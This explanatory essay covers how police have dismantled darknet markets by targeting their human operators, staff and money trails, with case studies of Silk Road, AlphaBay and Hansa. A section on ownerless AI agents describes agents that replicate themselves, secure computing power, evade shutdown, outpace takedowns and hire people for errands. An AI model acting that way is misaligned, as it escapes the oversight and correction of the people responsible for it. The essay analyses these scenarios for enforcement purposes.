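# Human intermediaries as the weak point of illicit online operations, and what this means for AI agents without owners

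## The people behind illicit online operations

An illicit online operation is an internet service that breaks the law or helps others break it. The best documented are darknet markets, where people trade illegal goods using software that hides the location of the site and its users. Other examples are networks of hijacked computers, encrypted phone networks that sell to criminals, and services that launder cryptocurrency. All of them rely on technology that keeps participants anonymous. Police have still stopped many of them, mostly without breaking that technology. In some cases they found the person in charge or traced a parcel to someone's address. In others, a staff member changed sides or an officer posed as a customer.

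Each of these methods needs a person somewhere in the operation. AI systems can now work for long stretches unsupervised, hold money and hire people, which raises the question of what police would do if software that nobody owned ran the operation. Europol, the European Union's police agency, wrote in *EU SOCTA 2025* (2025), its assessment of serious and organised crime, that fully autonomous AI "could pave the way for entirely AI-controlled criminal networks", a line quoted by SpaceDaily. Such a network might be harder to shut down because there would be nobody in charge to arrest, or easier because the software would have to find strangers to carry things for it.

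### Who does what

AlphaBay, in its day the largest darknet market in the world, makes a useful specimen because American prosecutors described its staff in detail. Lawfare's *Cybercrime Roundup* puts that staff at eight to ten people, for 40,000 vendors and 200,000 users. (The counts of vendors and users are soft: a notice from the American drug enforcement agency, the DEA's *AlphaBay, The Largest Online ‘dark Market,’ Shut Down* (2017), traces them to a claim by one staff member.)

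The operator is the person or group who runs a service and controls its servers and money. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* of June 2017, prosecutors alleged that Alexandre Cazes, a Canadian living in Bangkok, had this role. They said he made the final decisions on accounts, disputes, salaries and security, and controlled the commission that the site took on every sale. An operator in that position can reveal practically everything. When Thai police arrested Cazes, his laptop was open and unencrypted. Investigators found text files on it with the passwords for the site, its servers and other online identities, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Colorado Man Sentenced to 11 Years in Prison*. Cazes died soon afterwards, so no court tested the charges against him.

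An administrator keeps the technical systems running. AlphaBay had a "security administrator" with high-level access to the site and partial control over other people's accounts. Someone in that job is likely to know where the servers are and how the operator protects them, though not necessarily the operator's name. The operator can also be the administrator, and prosecutors called Cazes himself the administrator.

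Moderators settle quarrels between buyers and sellers. At AlphaBay they could refund payments, see how much money other members held and join staff-only discussions. Bryan Herrell, a moderator from Colorado who worked under pseudonyms and took his pay in bitcoin, got 11 years in prison. Even a moderator who never sees a server password knows his colleagues' screen names, their working hours and the address his wages come from.

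Vendors hold and sell the goods. They know their suppliers, and they learn where their customers live because they need addresses to ship parcels. Couriers move the goods. In a compartmentalised organisation, where each participant knows too little to identify the others, a courier may know only some hiding places and a chat account.

Money handlers convert cryptocurrency into ordinary currency, and they often give a name to a bank or an exchange when they do. The hosting provider, which rents out the server, may not know what is on it but has payment records, connection logs and physical possession of the machine. Customers are numerous and know almost nothing about the staff, but they have packages, messages from vendors and their own addresses.

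### What the technology hides, and what it leaves behind

Tor is free software that encrypts a user's traffic and passes it through a chain of relays, so that no single relay reveals both the user and the request. It grew out of work at the US Naval Research Laboratory and has many lawful uses. A hidden service, or onion service, is a site that exists only inside Tor. According to the Tor Project, which maintains the software, the visitor and the site each choose three relays and their two chains connect, which hides each one's internet address from the other. The site's address is a cryptographic key, so a visitor can check that a page comes from whoever holds the matching private key. The check doesn't identify that person, so if police get the private key, they can run the site at the same address and visitors will see nothing wrong.

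Bitcoin hides less than its early users hoped. Every payment goes into the blockchain, a public ledger that anyone can read, with addresses in place of names. *Argumentation Schemes for Blockchain Deanonymization* (2023) sets out how investigators work from there:

1. They group addresses that probably belong together. When one payment draws on several addresses, whoever made it presumably held the keys to all of them. Change from a payment is another clue, since it normally goes back to an address that the payer controls.
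2. They look for a link between the group and an exchange, a company that trades cryptocurrency for ordinary money.
3. They ask the exchange for its customer's details.

The last step identifies the owner. Grouping shows that addresses share an owner but not who that is, as *Watch Your Back* (2022) points out, and some addresses in effect have two owners, an exchange and the customer to whom it has assigned the address. Users can also make the first step unreliable. Mixing services shuffle many people's coins together, and a type of joint payment called CoinJoin has several payers by design, so the assumption about shared keys fails. AlphaBay ran its own mixer and also accepted Monero, a currency with built-in concealment.

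Escrow lets strangers trade without having to trust each other. The buyer pays a third party, usually the market, which holds the money until the buyer confirms that the goods have arrived. This gives the market's operator custody of everybody's money and the chance to steal it. EMCDDA and Europol's *Drugs and the darknet* (2017), a joint study by the EU's drug-monitoring and police agencies, recorded how 89 markets had closed. In 31 cases the operators ran off with the escrow funds, while police raids closed 14 markets. Some markets offered a safer version of escrow in which any two of buyer, seller and market must sign before the money moves, but traders did not always choose it.

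AlphaBay hosted its own message system, forum, user accounts and payment addresses, so a copy of its servers would show investigators who traded with whom, under which screen names, and where the money went next. It would contain few real names, because the site told users to keep identifying details out of their profiles and required vendors to encrypt their messages. The records would mostly provide leads, such as a payment address to trace, a screen name that someone also used elsewhere, or a home address that a careless buyer typed without encrypting it. Even if a seizure closes a market, the effect on the level of illicit activity tends to be short-lived, according to Jardine (2021) in *Policing the Cybercrime Script of Darknet Drug Markets*.

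### Four ways in

Identifying the operator is the most promising approach because a few people control so much of the operation. *Influence, infrastructure, and recentering cybercrime policing* (2021) uses the term "infrastructural policing" for targeting the small number of administrators who keep a market's infrastructure running. Investigators often search an operator's past for a mistake, such as the old forum posts that gave away the founder of the market Silk Road. A single mistake can be enough, even years later, but this method only works if there is a person who made one.

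Police turn insiders by exploiting fear or resentment. A moderator facing a sentence like Herrell's has a reason to hand over passwords and chat logs, or to keep working while police watch. What police learn depends on what the insider knows, which operations limit through compartmentalisation.

People who rely on anonymity are easier to impersonate. Staff who have never met their employer, for example, cannot easily tell when somebody else takes over his account. Police can pose as a buyer, continue a vendor's conversations after arresting him, or run an entire market. They need passwords or keys to take over an existing identity, so they usually do this after an arrest or a seizure.

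The remaining approach is to follow goods or money. This can work even when nobody makes a mistake online, because drugs have to travel and most people eventually want to spend what they earn. Jardine divides a darknet drug purchase into gathering information, opening an account, making the exchange and taking delivery, and finds examples of effective police action at every stage. Delivery is the only stage that software cannot completely hide. But tracing a parcel leads to a buyer or a vendor, who is at the edge of the operation and may be unable to name anyone nearer its centre.

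Police often target a market's staff, vendors and infrastructure together. When they closed Archetyp Market in June 2025, they arrested its alleged administrator at his home in Spain and, in the same three days, went after moderators, leading vendors and the technical infrastructure (The Record, *Police dismantle Archetyp dark web drug market, arrest administrator*). The market had about 3,200 vendors and more than 600,000 users (Riehle, 2025, *Darknet Trading Platform 'Archetyp Market' Shut Down*). Police made eight arrests, including the administrator's.

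### An AI agent without an owner

An AI agent is an AI system that not only answers questions but also runs programs, sends messages and, if it has the means, spends money. An AI agent without an owner keeps operating with no person or organisation directing it or taking responsibility for it.

An AI agent could end up without an owner through neglect. In *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, a work of speculative design, Hu and Fangting (2026) imagine a blockchain agent that keeps trading after its owner dies or loses the keys, or after members abandon the online collective that owns it, with "no operator to subpoena". An agent could also escape. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "rogue replication" for an agent that copies itself, secures computing power and evades shutdown, leaving a population of copies that runs without anyone's authorisation. Or somebody could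 release an agent on purpose, as an open-ended experiment or out of malice, a possibility that Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) take seriously in *Self-Sovereign Agent*.

An agent directed by a criminal has an operator, whom police can look for in the usual ways. An agent with a hidden owner has one too. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats hidden and missing owners together, which suits its purpose because a court has nobody to hold responsible in either case. It suggests acting against the agent itself by seizing its operating funds or core software, much as maritime courts arrest a ship when its owner is out of reach. For an investigator, the difference between a hidden owner and a missing one is large, because a hidden owner can still make a mistake that identifies him. Escaped copies of a company's agent are a borderline case, because the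 law may still hold the company responsible but the company can no longer switch them off.

Having no owner is also a different thing from being able to last. An agent whose dead owner's credit card pays for its server stops when the card does. Qu and colleagues describe four levels of independence. At the lowest, a human sponsor supplies the accounts and the money, and ends the agent by withdrawing them. At the next, the agent pays its own way, which requires that its expected revenue at least cover its operating costs:

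$$\mathbb{E}[R] \geq C_{\text{op}}$$

The costs comprise model use, outside tools, servers, transaction fees and the waste from failed attempts. Such an agent still depends on a particular host or an identity-checked account, and closing that stops it however much money it has. At the third level the agent starts copies of itself elsewhere, and it survives as long as new copies appear faster than others can remove them:

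$$\lambda_{\text{spawn}} > \lambda_{\text{takedown}}$$

At the fourth, it also rewrites its own methods as conditions change. Human helpers matter in the second inequality because, if each new copy needs a person to open an account under a real name, the number of willing people limits the left-hand side.

In principle software could do much of what AlphaBay's staff did.

| Role | What an agent could do itself | Where a person still comes in |
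|---|---|---|
| Operator or administrator | Run the site, set the rules, hold the keys and the wallet | Opening accounts that require proof of identity |
| Moderator | Settle disputes, issue refunds, answer users | Nowhere, in principle |
| Vendor | Advertise, take orders, supply digital goods | Obtaining, storing and packing physical goods |
| Courier | Give instructions | Carrying the goods |
| Money handler | Receive, hold and spend cryptocurrency | Bank accounts and identity-checked exchanges |
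| Hosting provider | Rent servers from companies that take cryptocurrency | Owning and running the machines |
| Customer | Buy computing power and services | Buying anything for human use |

Some of this replacement predates capable AI. In 2019 the security writer Schneier, in *The Evolution of Darknets*, quoted an account of drug sellers who had moved to messaging apps, where simple bots could handle the merchant's side of a whole sale without a person. Any person or program that holds the keys to a cryptocurrency wallet can use it. But under existing rules an AI cannot set up a company without legal persons to oversee it, according to *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026), so an agent would need people to lend their names to a corporate front. It could try to hire people for physical work, and Qu and colleagues mention a platform, RentaHuman, that already lets agents pay people for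 errands.

Investigators cannot offer an ownerless AI agent a shorter prison sentence in exchange for cooperation, and if they search for its operator, they find either no one or someone who lost control of it long ago. They can still question its human helpers, such as couriers, just as they could if a person had hired them. They can also pose as customers or suppliers to any operation that deals with strangers.

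An agent depends on its hosting provider more than a human operator does. A person who loses a server still has his memory and perhaps his savings, and can start again elsewhere, but an agent that loses every machine it runs on has stopped, unless, as Hu and Fangting suppose, it stays inactive on a blockchain until somebody pays for its next transaction.

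## Silk Road: an operator identified by his own old posts

Silk Road was the first darknet market to become widely known. It opened in early 2011 as a Tor hidden service and accepted only bitcoin. Thousands of vendors had sold about $183 million worth of illegal drugs there by the time American agents closed it in October 2013, according to a government estimate repeated in the appeals court's opinion, *United States of America v. Ulbricht* (Lynch, 2017). The operator called himself Dread Pirate Roberts, a name that passes from one man to the next in *The Princess Bride*. Undercover agents started buying drugs on the site in November 2011 and made more than 100 purchases, according to *Defendant Charged With Drug Trafficking, Hacking, Money Laundering* (Krebs on Security, 2013). But the purchases led to vendors rather than the operator, and after almost two years no investigator knew who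 Roberts was.

### Alford's search

In January 2011 someone using the name "altoid" mentioned Silk Road on two internet forums, one about hallucinogenic mushrooms and one about Bitcoin. He wrote as if he had just come across the site, compared it to an anonymous Amazon and pointed readers to a blog with directions. A third forum rejected his post as spam. In October altoid returned to the Bitcoin forum to look for a programmer to join a start-up, and asked applicants to write to a Gmail address made up of Ross Ulbricht's full name.

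Gary Alford, an investigator for the IRS, the American tax agency, joined a drug task force on the case in February 2013. He had no great technical expertise, but he reasoned that somebody must have used the ordinary internet to tell the first customers where to find a site hidden inside Tor. According to *The incredibly simple story of how the gov’t Googled Ross Ulbricht* (2015), a report from the trial, Alford testified that he searched Google for pages from before 31 January 2011 that mentioned both Silk Road and ".onion", the ending of Tor addresses. Hardly anyone outside the project could have known about the market that early. The search turned up altoid, and Alford read altoid's other posts until he found the Gmail address.

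He did this over two weekends at the turn of June 2013, according to The New York Times' *The Tax Sleuth Who Took Down A Drug Lord* (2015). Altoid had deleted one of the posts, but another user had quoted it in a reply, so the text survived. (The newspaper says it was the post with the email address. The trial report says it was the January one.)

Alford expected the name to cause some excitement, but his supervisors showed no interest, and he did not get the subpoenas and surveillance he asked for. That summer he told the FBI's main team that he had a suspect in San Francisco, and nobody followed up. An agent who was in the room later told The New York Times that no one took Alford's task force seriously.

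Ulbricht hid his link to a website giving directions to Silk Road well enough that other investigators followed the wrong man. Jared Der-Yeghiayan, an agent with the Department of Homeland Security, suspected Mark Karpeles, who owned the bitcoin exchange Mt. Gox, because Karpeles controlled the server that hosted the site. In August 2013 Der-Yeghiayan got a warrant for Karpeles's email and learned that the site belonged to a customer of Karpeles's hosting business. Prosecutors explained in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Ross William Ulbricht* (2015) that the customer was Ulbricht, who had registered under the name Richard Page.

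Marcy Wheeler, a journalist who writes about surveillance, doubts that the delay was innocent. In emptywheel's *The Heroic IRS Agent Story Should Raise More Questions about Silk Road*, she suggests that the FBI may have preferred not to know that an American ran the site, because knowing would have made it harder to justify searching a foreign server without a warrant. She has no direct evidence for this, and the pursuit of Karpeles counts against it, at least for Der-Yeghiayan, who is unlikely to have sought the Karpeles warrant in August if he already had Ulbricht's name. Rivalry between agencies seems enough to explain the delay.

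### Fitting the evidence together

In early September Alford asked a colleague to run Ulbricht's name through the records again, and she found a report from July. Officers at the Canadian border had intercepted a package of nine forged identity documents addressed to Ulbricht's apartment in San Francisco. When agents visited the apartment, they recognised him from the photographs on the documents. He told them that "hypothetically" anyone could buy such documents on a site called Silk Road. The agents recorded the remark without knowing that he ran the site.

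Alford telephoned the prosecutor, Serrin Turner, who looked up the address and found that it was a few hundred feet from a café where Roberts had logged in to Silk Road. On a conference call later that day, Alford mentioned that Ulbricht had used the screen name "Frosty" on a forum for programmers. Christopher Tarbell of the FBI stopped him, because Frosty was the name of the computer Roberts logged in from.

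The forum was Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's technical questions. In March 2012 Ulbricht asked there, under his own name, how to connect a program to a Tor hidden service. Less than a minute later he changed the account name to "frosty", according to a news account quoted in Schneier on Security's *Silk Road Author Arrested Due to Bad Operational Security* (2013). Investigators later found identical code on a Silk Road server.

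Each piece of evidence was weak on its own. Alford had the name of somebody who had talked about Silk Road early and shared Roberts's taste in free-market economists. Homeland Security had a man who bought forged documents. The FBI had a copy of the server, which had led it to a computer's name and a café but not to a suspect. The combination was persuasive because the agencies had found the pieces separately. The Google search produced the name, but the name went unused for three months until the FBI could check it against what it knew about the server. Accounts such as Motherboard's *The Google Search That Took Down Ross Ulbricht* still give the search most of the credit.

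The FBI then obtained court orders to record when Ulbricht's devices were online and which addresses they contacted, but not what they sent or received. The times he was online matched Roberts's activity on the site.

### The arrest and the laptop

Der-Yeghiayan had meanwhile been working for Roberts. The government had persuaded some of Silk Road's junior staff to hand over their accounts, and he used one of these, "Cirrus", to answer users' complaints and talk to Roberts in the private staff chat. He could therefore tell when Roberts was at work, but not who Roberts was.

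On 1 October 2013 agents watched Ulbricht enter a public library in San Francisco. A few minutes later Roberts appeared in the staff chat. Der-Yeghiayan, as Cirrus, asked Roberts to look at some messages that users had flagged, which required him to log in to the market itself. When Roberts logged in, Der-Yeghiayan gave the signal, and other agents arrested Ulbricht and took his laptop. Alford missed the arrest because of limits on his travel budget.

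The timing mattered for two reasons. First, more than one person can use a pseudonym, so the agents wanted to catch Ulbricht while he was acting as Roberts. His screen showed the conversation with Cirrus, and he had just used a page called "Mastermind" that only Roberts could open. Second, shutting down a computer with an encrypted disk can lock its contents behind a password that the suspect may refuse to give.

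According to Lynch, investigators searching the laptop found thousands of pages of chats with staff, a journal about creating and running the market, a copy of its database, and spreadsheets of its servers, expenses and profits. The laptop also held about $18 million in bitcoin, about 89 per cent of which had come from Silk Road's servers. Some of the recorded expenses matched Amazon receipts in Ulbricht's Gmail account, including one for an $89.54 air filter.

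At the trial in early 2015, Ulbricht's lawyers admitted that he had founded Silk Road but argued that he had sold it in 2011 and that the real Roberts had lured him back at the end to take the blame. The pirate's name suited this story, and a friend, Richard Bates, testified that Ulbricht had told him about a sale. But Roberts had signed his public messages with the same private cryptographic key for as long as the site existed, and that key was on the laptop. The laptop also held a chat from December 2011 in which Ulbricht wrote that two people knew about his role but were convinced he had sold the site. The jury convicted him on all seven counts after about three and a half hours.

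### The dispute over the server

How the FBI found the server is still in dispute. *Declaration of Christopher Tarbell* (Tarbell, 2014), which the agent signed under penalty of perjury, gives the government's version. In early June 2013, he and a colleague typed entries into Silk Road's login page and examined the packets of data that came back. Every packet carries its sender's address, which for a hidden service should be the address of a Tor relay, but some of these carried a different one. When Tarbell entered that address in an ordinary browser, he saw the box of distorted letters from the login page that users must copy to prove they are human. He concluded that Ulbricht had set up the page badly and it was leaking the server's real address.

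The address led to a data centre in Iceland. On 23 July police in Reykjavik secretly copied the server, and a few days later they gave the FBI the copy. It contained sales records, users' private messages, the site's code and the addresses of other servers.

Joshua Horowitz, one of Ulbricht's lawyers, called this implausible. Horowitz (2014), *Declaration of Joshua J Horowitz*, notes that the server was set to refuse connections to the market from every address except its own and that of a second Silk Road machine, so Tarbell's browser should have got nothing. The only record of the discovery that prosecutors produced was 19 lines of the server's log from 11 June. These showed a visitor reaching the login page of phpMyAdmin, a common database tool, but no part of the market. The FBI had not saved the packets, although standard software offers to save them when the user closes it. Nicholas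 Weaver, a computer security researcher, read the log the same way. Schneier on Security's *How Did the Feds Identity Dread Pirate Roberts?* quotes him as concluding that the agents contacted the address directly and saw no leak. If he is right, they already had the address and have not explained where they got it.

Two points favour Tarbell. The settings file dated from 7 June and Horowitz had no earlier version, so a leak in the first days of the month remains possible. Ulbricht's work log also recorded leaks of server addresses in March and May, after which he had to change machines. Neither point explains why the agents kept no packets or why the server log shows the wrong page. It is plausible that Silk Road leaked its address at some point, but less plausible that the FBI found it exactly as Tarbell described.

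The court never settled the matter. Forrest (2014), in *United States of America v. Ross William Ulbricht*, refused to exclude the evidence because a defendant can challenge a search only if he had a personal privacy interest in the thing searched, and Ulbricht had not claimed one in the server. She gave him a last chance to claim one in a statement that prosecutors could not have used to prove his guilt, though they could have used it against him if he testified. He declined, and she held no hearing on Tarbell's account. According to Techdirt's *Silk Road Judge Won't Examine FBI's Warrantless Server Hacking* (2014), prosecutors had also argued that the FBI could hack a foreign server without a warrant.

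If the agents did break into the server, a technical attack contributed more to the case than the usual story of a careless founder suggests. A break-in would not change how Alford found the name, since he had no access to the server.

### Two corrupt agents

A separate federal team in Baltimore was also investigating Silk Road, and two of its members were stealing. Carl Force of the Drug Enforcement Administration was its lead undercover agent, and Shaun Bridges of the Secret Service was its computer forensics expert. In January 2013 the team arrested Curtis Green, who worked for the market as "Flush", and gained access to his account. Bridges used it to reset vendors' passwords and take about $350,000 in bitcoin. An IRS agent traced nine transfers totalling about $820,000 from Mt. Gox to an investment account that Bridges had opened for his company (Gambaryan, 2015, *Affidavit of Special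 Agent Tigran Gambaryan in Support of Criminal Complaint*). Two days after the last transfer, Bridges swore out the warrant to seize Mt. Gox's money.

Force dealt with Roberts directly. In his authorised role as a drug dealer called "Nob", he sold Roberts information supposedly from a corrupt official, whom he had invented, and allegedly kept the $50,000 Roberts paid. Under a second name, unknown to his superiors, he sold Roberts information about the investigation for about $100,000. Under a third, he demanded $250,000 to keep quiet about Roberts's identity, but he named the wrong man and Roberts ignored him.

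Ulbricht blamed Green for the theft from the vendors, and his adviser Roger Clark suggested having Green killed, according to the IRS's *Senior Adviser to the operator of the Silk Road online black market*, which announced Clark's 20-year sentence. Ulbricht hired Nob for the murder and paid $80,000, and Force faked Green's death.

Both agents pleaded guilty to money laundering and obstruction of justice, and Force also to extortion. Force was sentenced to 78 months in prison and Bridges to 71. Their crimes could have damaged the case against Ulbricht. New York prosecutors removed any evidence Force might have touched from their case. The judge stopped the defence from telling jurors about Force because a grand jury was still investigating him in secret. Ulbricht learned about Bridges only after the trial. The appeals court found no error serious enough to overturn the verdict, partly because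 New York had run its own investigation.

The two agents had much the same opportunities as dishonest market staff, because they controlled other people's money under false names and their victims were unlikely to call the police. An AI agent holding cryptocurrency could tempt an investigator in the same way.

### How much of it was carelessness

Commentators mostly attribute Ulbricht's downfall to beginner's mistakes, and he did make several. He could have run the market without posting his own email address under a pseudonym he had already used to advertise it, having forged documents sent to his home, or keeping a journal. Krebs on Security quotes Weaver's astonishment that someone who ran Silk Road from an internet café, apparently without Tor, had lasted so long.

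Running the site exposed Ulbricht in other ways. A new market has to attract customers, and when he posted in January 2011, hardly anyone else could have told them about it. Any early advertisement would have come from someone close to the founder, which is why Alford's date limit worked so well. As the site grew, Ulbricht needed staff, so he had to recruit strangers and let them contact him. Der-Yeghiayan later gained access through one of those staff accounts. Ulbricht was also still learning to program. He took technical questions to a public forum and to Bates, who later testified against him, and he repaired the server's leaks himself, sometimes causing new ones.

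More staff would have spared Ulbricht some of this work, but each new hire would have been another person who could talk. "Everyone knows too much," he wrote in December 2011, as quoted in a PYMNTS headline. In 2013 a vendor threatened to publish the names and addresses of thousands of users. Ulbricht agreed to pay another user $150,000 to kill the vendor, and later $500,000 to have four more people killed. There is no evidence that anyone died, and prosecutors thought the supposed killer had cheated Ulbricht.

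Ulbricht made his most damaging mistakes between January 2011 and March 2012, before he could know how large the market would become or how hard the government would look for him. Even if he was more careful later, he could not remove what other people had quoted or what a website had stored.

An AI agent running a market might need no staff, but it would still have to find its first customers. An investigator could search for its earliest advertisements, as Alford did, though they might not lead to a person.

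### The sentence and the pardon

On 29 May 2015 Judge Katherine Forrest sentenced Ulbricht to life in prison. Prosecutors had asked for a term substantially above the 20-year minimum, and the probation office had recommended life. Forrest considered drug deaths that she linked to sales on the site, and the five killings for which he had paid a total of $650,000, although the New York prosecutors had not charged him over them. She also thought such a well-known case would deter others. The appeals court upheld the sentence in 2017, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2018. In January 2025 President Donald Trump gave Ulbricht a full pardon, and he left prison after more than eleven years.

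## Hansa: a market run by the police

After the FBI closed Silk Road, its users moved to other markets and total sales grew. Dutch police began investigating Hansa, a darknet market with about 3,600 dealers and more than 24,000 drug listings, in the autumn of 2016. To avoid the same result, they decided to take over the market secretly and run it themselves. Marinus Boekelo, one of the investigators, said in WIRED's *Operation Bayonet* that his team hoped to damage users' trust in darknet markets as a whole. Most of what is known about the operation comes from the Dutch officers. The American and German authorities did not answer WIRED's questions, so parts of the story have no independent confirmation.

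### The tip and the chat log

The investigation began with a tip from Bitdefender, a security company, about a server in a Dutch data centre. Tor hid the live market, but the administrators had left this development server, where they tested new features, exposed on the ordinary internet. Bitdefender has never explained how it found the server.

Dutch police got access to the data centre and monitored the server's traffic. They traced its connections to another server in the Netherlands and several in Germany. (WIRED's 2018 article describes police copying four servers. *The Hunt for the Dark Web's Biggest Kingpin, Part 3*, an excerpt from a later book by the journalist Andy Greenberg, describes them seizing six.) The servers held the market's code, its transaction records and its users' messages, but the users appeared only under pseudonyms.

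The administrators were less well hidden. One of the German servers contained a log of 17,000 chat messages between them, going back years. They called themselves HL and RonSwanson, but in some messages they used each other's full legal names, and one gave his home address. They were a 30-year-old from Siegen and a 31-year-old from Cologne. Unlike Ulbricht, who had put his name on a public forum, they had shared theirs only with each other, but they kept the conversation on one of the market's own machines.

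The servers also held the administrators' private PGP keys. PGP is a program for encrypting and signing messages, and anyone with a person's private key can sign as that person. Nils Andersen-Roed, a Dutch investigator, joked that the police could now post on forums as Hansa's founders. He and a colleague soon began to take the idea seriously.

German police were already investigating both men over Lul.to, a site that sold pirated e-books and audiobooks. The police could therefore arrest the men for piracy without mentioning Hansa, and the Dutch could then take the men's places.

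### Losing the market and finding it again

Before the police could act, the administrators moved the market to new servers hidden behind Tor, probably because they had noticed the police activity. The Dutch police could have asked for the administrators' arrest anyway and would likely have found the new servers through their computers. But that would only have shut the market down, so the police spent months looking for the servers while drug sales on Hansa continued.

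The administrators had moved their servers, but in April 2017 they made a payment from a bitcoin address that appeared in the old chat log. Police used Chainalysis tracing software to follow the payment to a bitcoin payment firm with an office in the Netherlands. They served the firm with a legal demand, and it identified the recipient as a hosting company in Lithuania.

Afilipoaie and Shortis (2018) write instead, in *Crypto-market enforcement*, that the two men revealed the Lithuanian location after their arrest. Petra Haandrikman, who led the Dutch team, told KrebsOnSecurity (2017) that her team already knew the location and asked Lithuania in advance for permission to act there. Her account better fits the speed of the takeover.

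### Taking the administrators' places

German police raided both homes on 20 June 2017, when they expected the men to be at their keyboards, and seized their computers with the disks unencrypted. They then signalled to the Dutch, who had obtained court authorisation for the takeover, according to the Europol statement in domain-b's *Dark days for ‘dark web’* (2017).

Dutch officers at the Lithuanian data centre linked Hansa's database to servers in the Netherlands, which gave them a copy that updated in real time. They then copied the site's code. Two versions of the market ran side by side for a while, so users never saw it go offline. Within three days the whole site was on police servers.

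The police needed more than the servers, because Hansa's four moderators were used to talking to their employers through Tox, an encrypted chat program, and would have noticed if both had disappeared. Under questioning, the two administrators handed over their account credentials, including those for Tox. The officers had also studied the old conversations closely enough to imitate how the administrators dealt with staff and users. A team took turns playing the two men and settling the disputes that moderators passed up. Gert Ras, the head of the unit, said the quality of the service improved. As far as anyone could tell, the moderators suspected nothing, and they went on working for the police.

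An AI agent in the administrators' position would have to store its keys, account details and past conversations somewhere, even though it would have no home to raid and could not be caught at a keyboard. If police found that place before the agent could move or change its keys, they might have everything they needed to impersonate it, without persuading anyone to talk.

### What the police changed

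Once in control, the officers rewrote parts of the site to collect information that it had previously protected or discarded.

| Feature | What police did | What they obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords, which the site stored only in scrambled form | Recorded them in readable form | Users' passwords |
| Automatic encryption of messages | Saved each message before encrypting it | Many buyers' home addresses |
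| Automatic removal of hidden data from product photos | Saved a copy of each photo first, and faked a fault that deleted all existing photos so that sellers had to upload them again | Locations of more than 50 sellers |
| A backup file that let sellers recover their bitcoin if the site failed | Replaced the text file with an Excel file that contacted the police when a seller opened it | Internet addresses of 64 sellers |
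| Escrow that required two of three parties to sign | Disabled it | The ability to seize users' bitcoin |

These changes worked because users relied on the site for tasks such as encrypting addresses and removing metadata from photos, and could not check whether it still did them. None of the changes broke Tor or the encryption itself.

### AlphaBay's users arrive

While the Dutch were preparing the takeover, the FBI told them it had found an AlphaBay server in the Netherlands and was about to close AlphaBay. That market was much larger than Hansa. If it closed while the Dutch were running Hansa, many of its users would move straight to a market under police control.

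American investigators had identified AlphaBay's founder, Alexandre Cazes, through a mistake from the market's first weeks. In December 2014 AlphaBay's forum sent new members a welcome email with Cazes's personal Hotmail address in its header. The forum's password-recovery emails contained it too. Investigators learned of this only in December 2016, according to the government complaint quoted in VICE's *Alleged Dark Web Kingpin Doxed Himself With His Personal Hotmail Address*. The address led them to other sites where, as Lawfare explains, Cazes had used the name "Alpha02", his pseudonym as AlphaBay's administrator, along with the name of his company. FBI analysts then found a chain of bitcoin payments that connected him to the market.

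As with Ulbricht, police wanted Cazes's laptop open and unlocked. They knew the disk encrypted itself whenever he closed the lid because he had boasted about it under another pseudonym on a forum for pick-up artists. The forum also showed when he was online.

The arrest in Bangkok on 5 July nearly failed. *The Hunt for the Dark Web’s Biggest Kingpin, Part 5* describes how agents in Lithuania accidentally crashed AlphaBay's server while copying it, which could have warned Cazes, so Thai police had to move at once. An undercover officer reversed a car into his front gate and insisted on paying for the damage until he came outside. Another officer ran upstairs and reached the laptop while it was still logged in to AlphaBay. American prosecutors hoped to recruit Cazes as an informant, but in the week before his death he refused to answer nearly all questions without a lawyer.

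The FBI at first said nothing about its part in AlphaBay's disappearance. Haandrikman said that the FBI wanted it to look like an exit scam, in which a market's operators run off with their users' money. *A Qualitative Evaluation of Two Different Law Enforcement Approaches* (Bradley and Stringhini, 2019) examines discussions from two Reddit forums about darknet markets. In the first week, nearly half of the comments that offered an explanation suggested an exit scam. Hansa was the replacement that users recommended most, mainly because they thought its two-signature escrow, which the police had already disabled, would protect them from another exit scam.

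Users also had few other places to go. Only Hansa and Dream Market were close to AlphaBay's size, according to Reason's *Five Lessons from the Hansa and AlphaBay Busts*. New registrations at Hansa rose to more than 5,000 a day, eight times the usual rate. The site could handle the growth, but the officers couldn't keep up with the roughly 1,000 transactions a day that Dutch law required them to track and report to Europol. So they closed registration for a time, and one user sold his account on Reddit for $40. Nobody found the closure suspicious, because other markets had done the same when rivals shut down.

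### What the police got out of it

On 20 July the police replaced Hansa with a seizure notice and announced that they had been running the market. They had been in full control for 27 days, presumably counting from the end of the three-day move. They had observed about 27,000 transactions and had at least some data on 420,000 users. MacKinney (2017) reports that about 10,000 foreign addresses of Hansa buyers went to Europol, which passed such information on to police in other countries.

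They also seized 1,200 bitcoin from the market, worth about $12 million when WIRED published its account in 2018. In the week of the announcement, Dutch police arrested a seller in Krimpen aan den IJssel and seized accounts containing about €2 million in bitcoin, according to DutchNews (2017).

By early 2018 the Dutch had arrested a dozen of Hansa's top vendors and planned more arrests. They had visited about 50 buyers at home to tell them that the police knew about their purchases, but had arrested only one, who bought in large quantities. That February the DEA announced similar visits to suspected opioid buyers across the United States, based on data from Hansa.

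These numbers are small compared with 420,000 users. Some of the Reddit commenters had predicted that police would have too much data to investigate properly. The early arrest figures are consistent with that, but some cases take years, and the visits suggest that police never meant to prosecute most buyers.

### Did users behave differently afterwards?

*Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues, 2019) used 133 million bitcoin transactions to measure how quickly trade recovered from 24 ordinary closures, including police raids and exit scams. Total trade across all markets recovered within nine days on average, with a median of three. The paper also estimated how many of a market's regular users would have come back if it had stayed open. Five days after a closure, the number trading elsewhere was 85 per cent of that estimate. About two-thirds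 of those who moved went to the same market, usually the largest one left. Those who stopped trading were mostly small customers.

*Lost in the Dream* (van Wegberg and Verburgh, 2018) traced the histories of all 220 vendors who registered on Dream Market's forum in July and August 2017, by looking up their usernames and PGP keys in a search engine that covered several markets. About half had come from AlphaBay, 8 per cent had sold on both AlphaBay and Hansa, and only 2 per cent came from Hansa alone. The search found no earlier history for the remaining 40 per cent.

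The paper describes this as an early sign of a "game-changing" intervention. It argues that many of the apparently new vendors were old ones who had abandoned their names and keys after learning that police had been watching. That would have harmed their business, because a vendor who starts again loses the reviews and customers built up under the old name.

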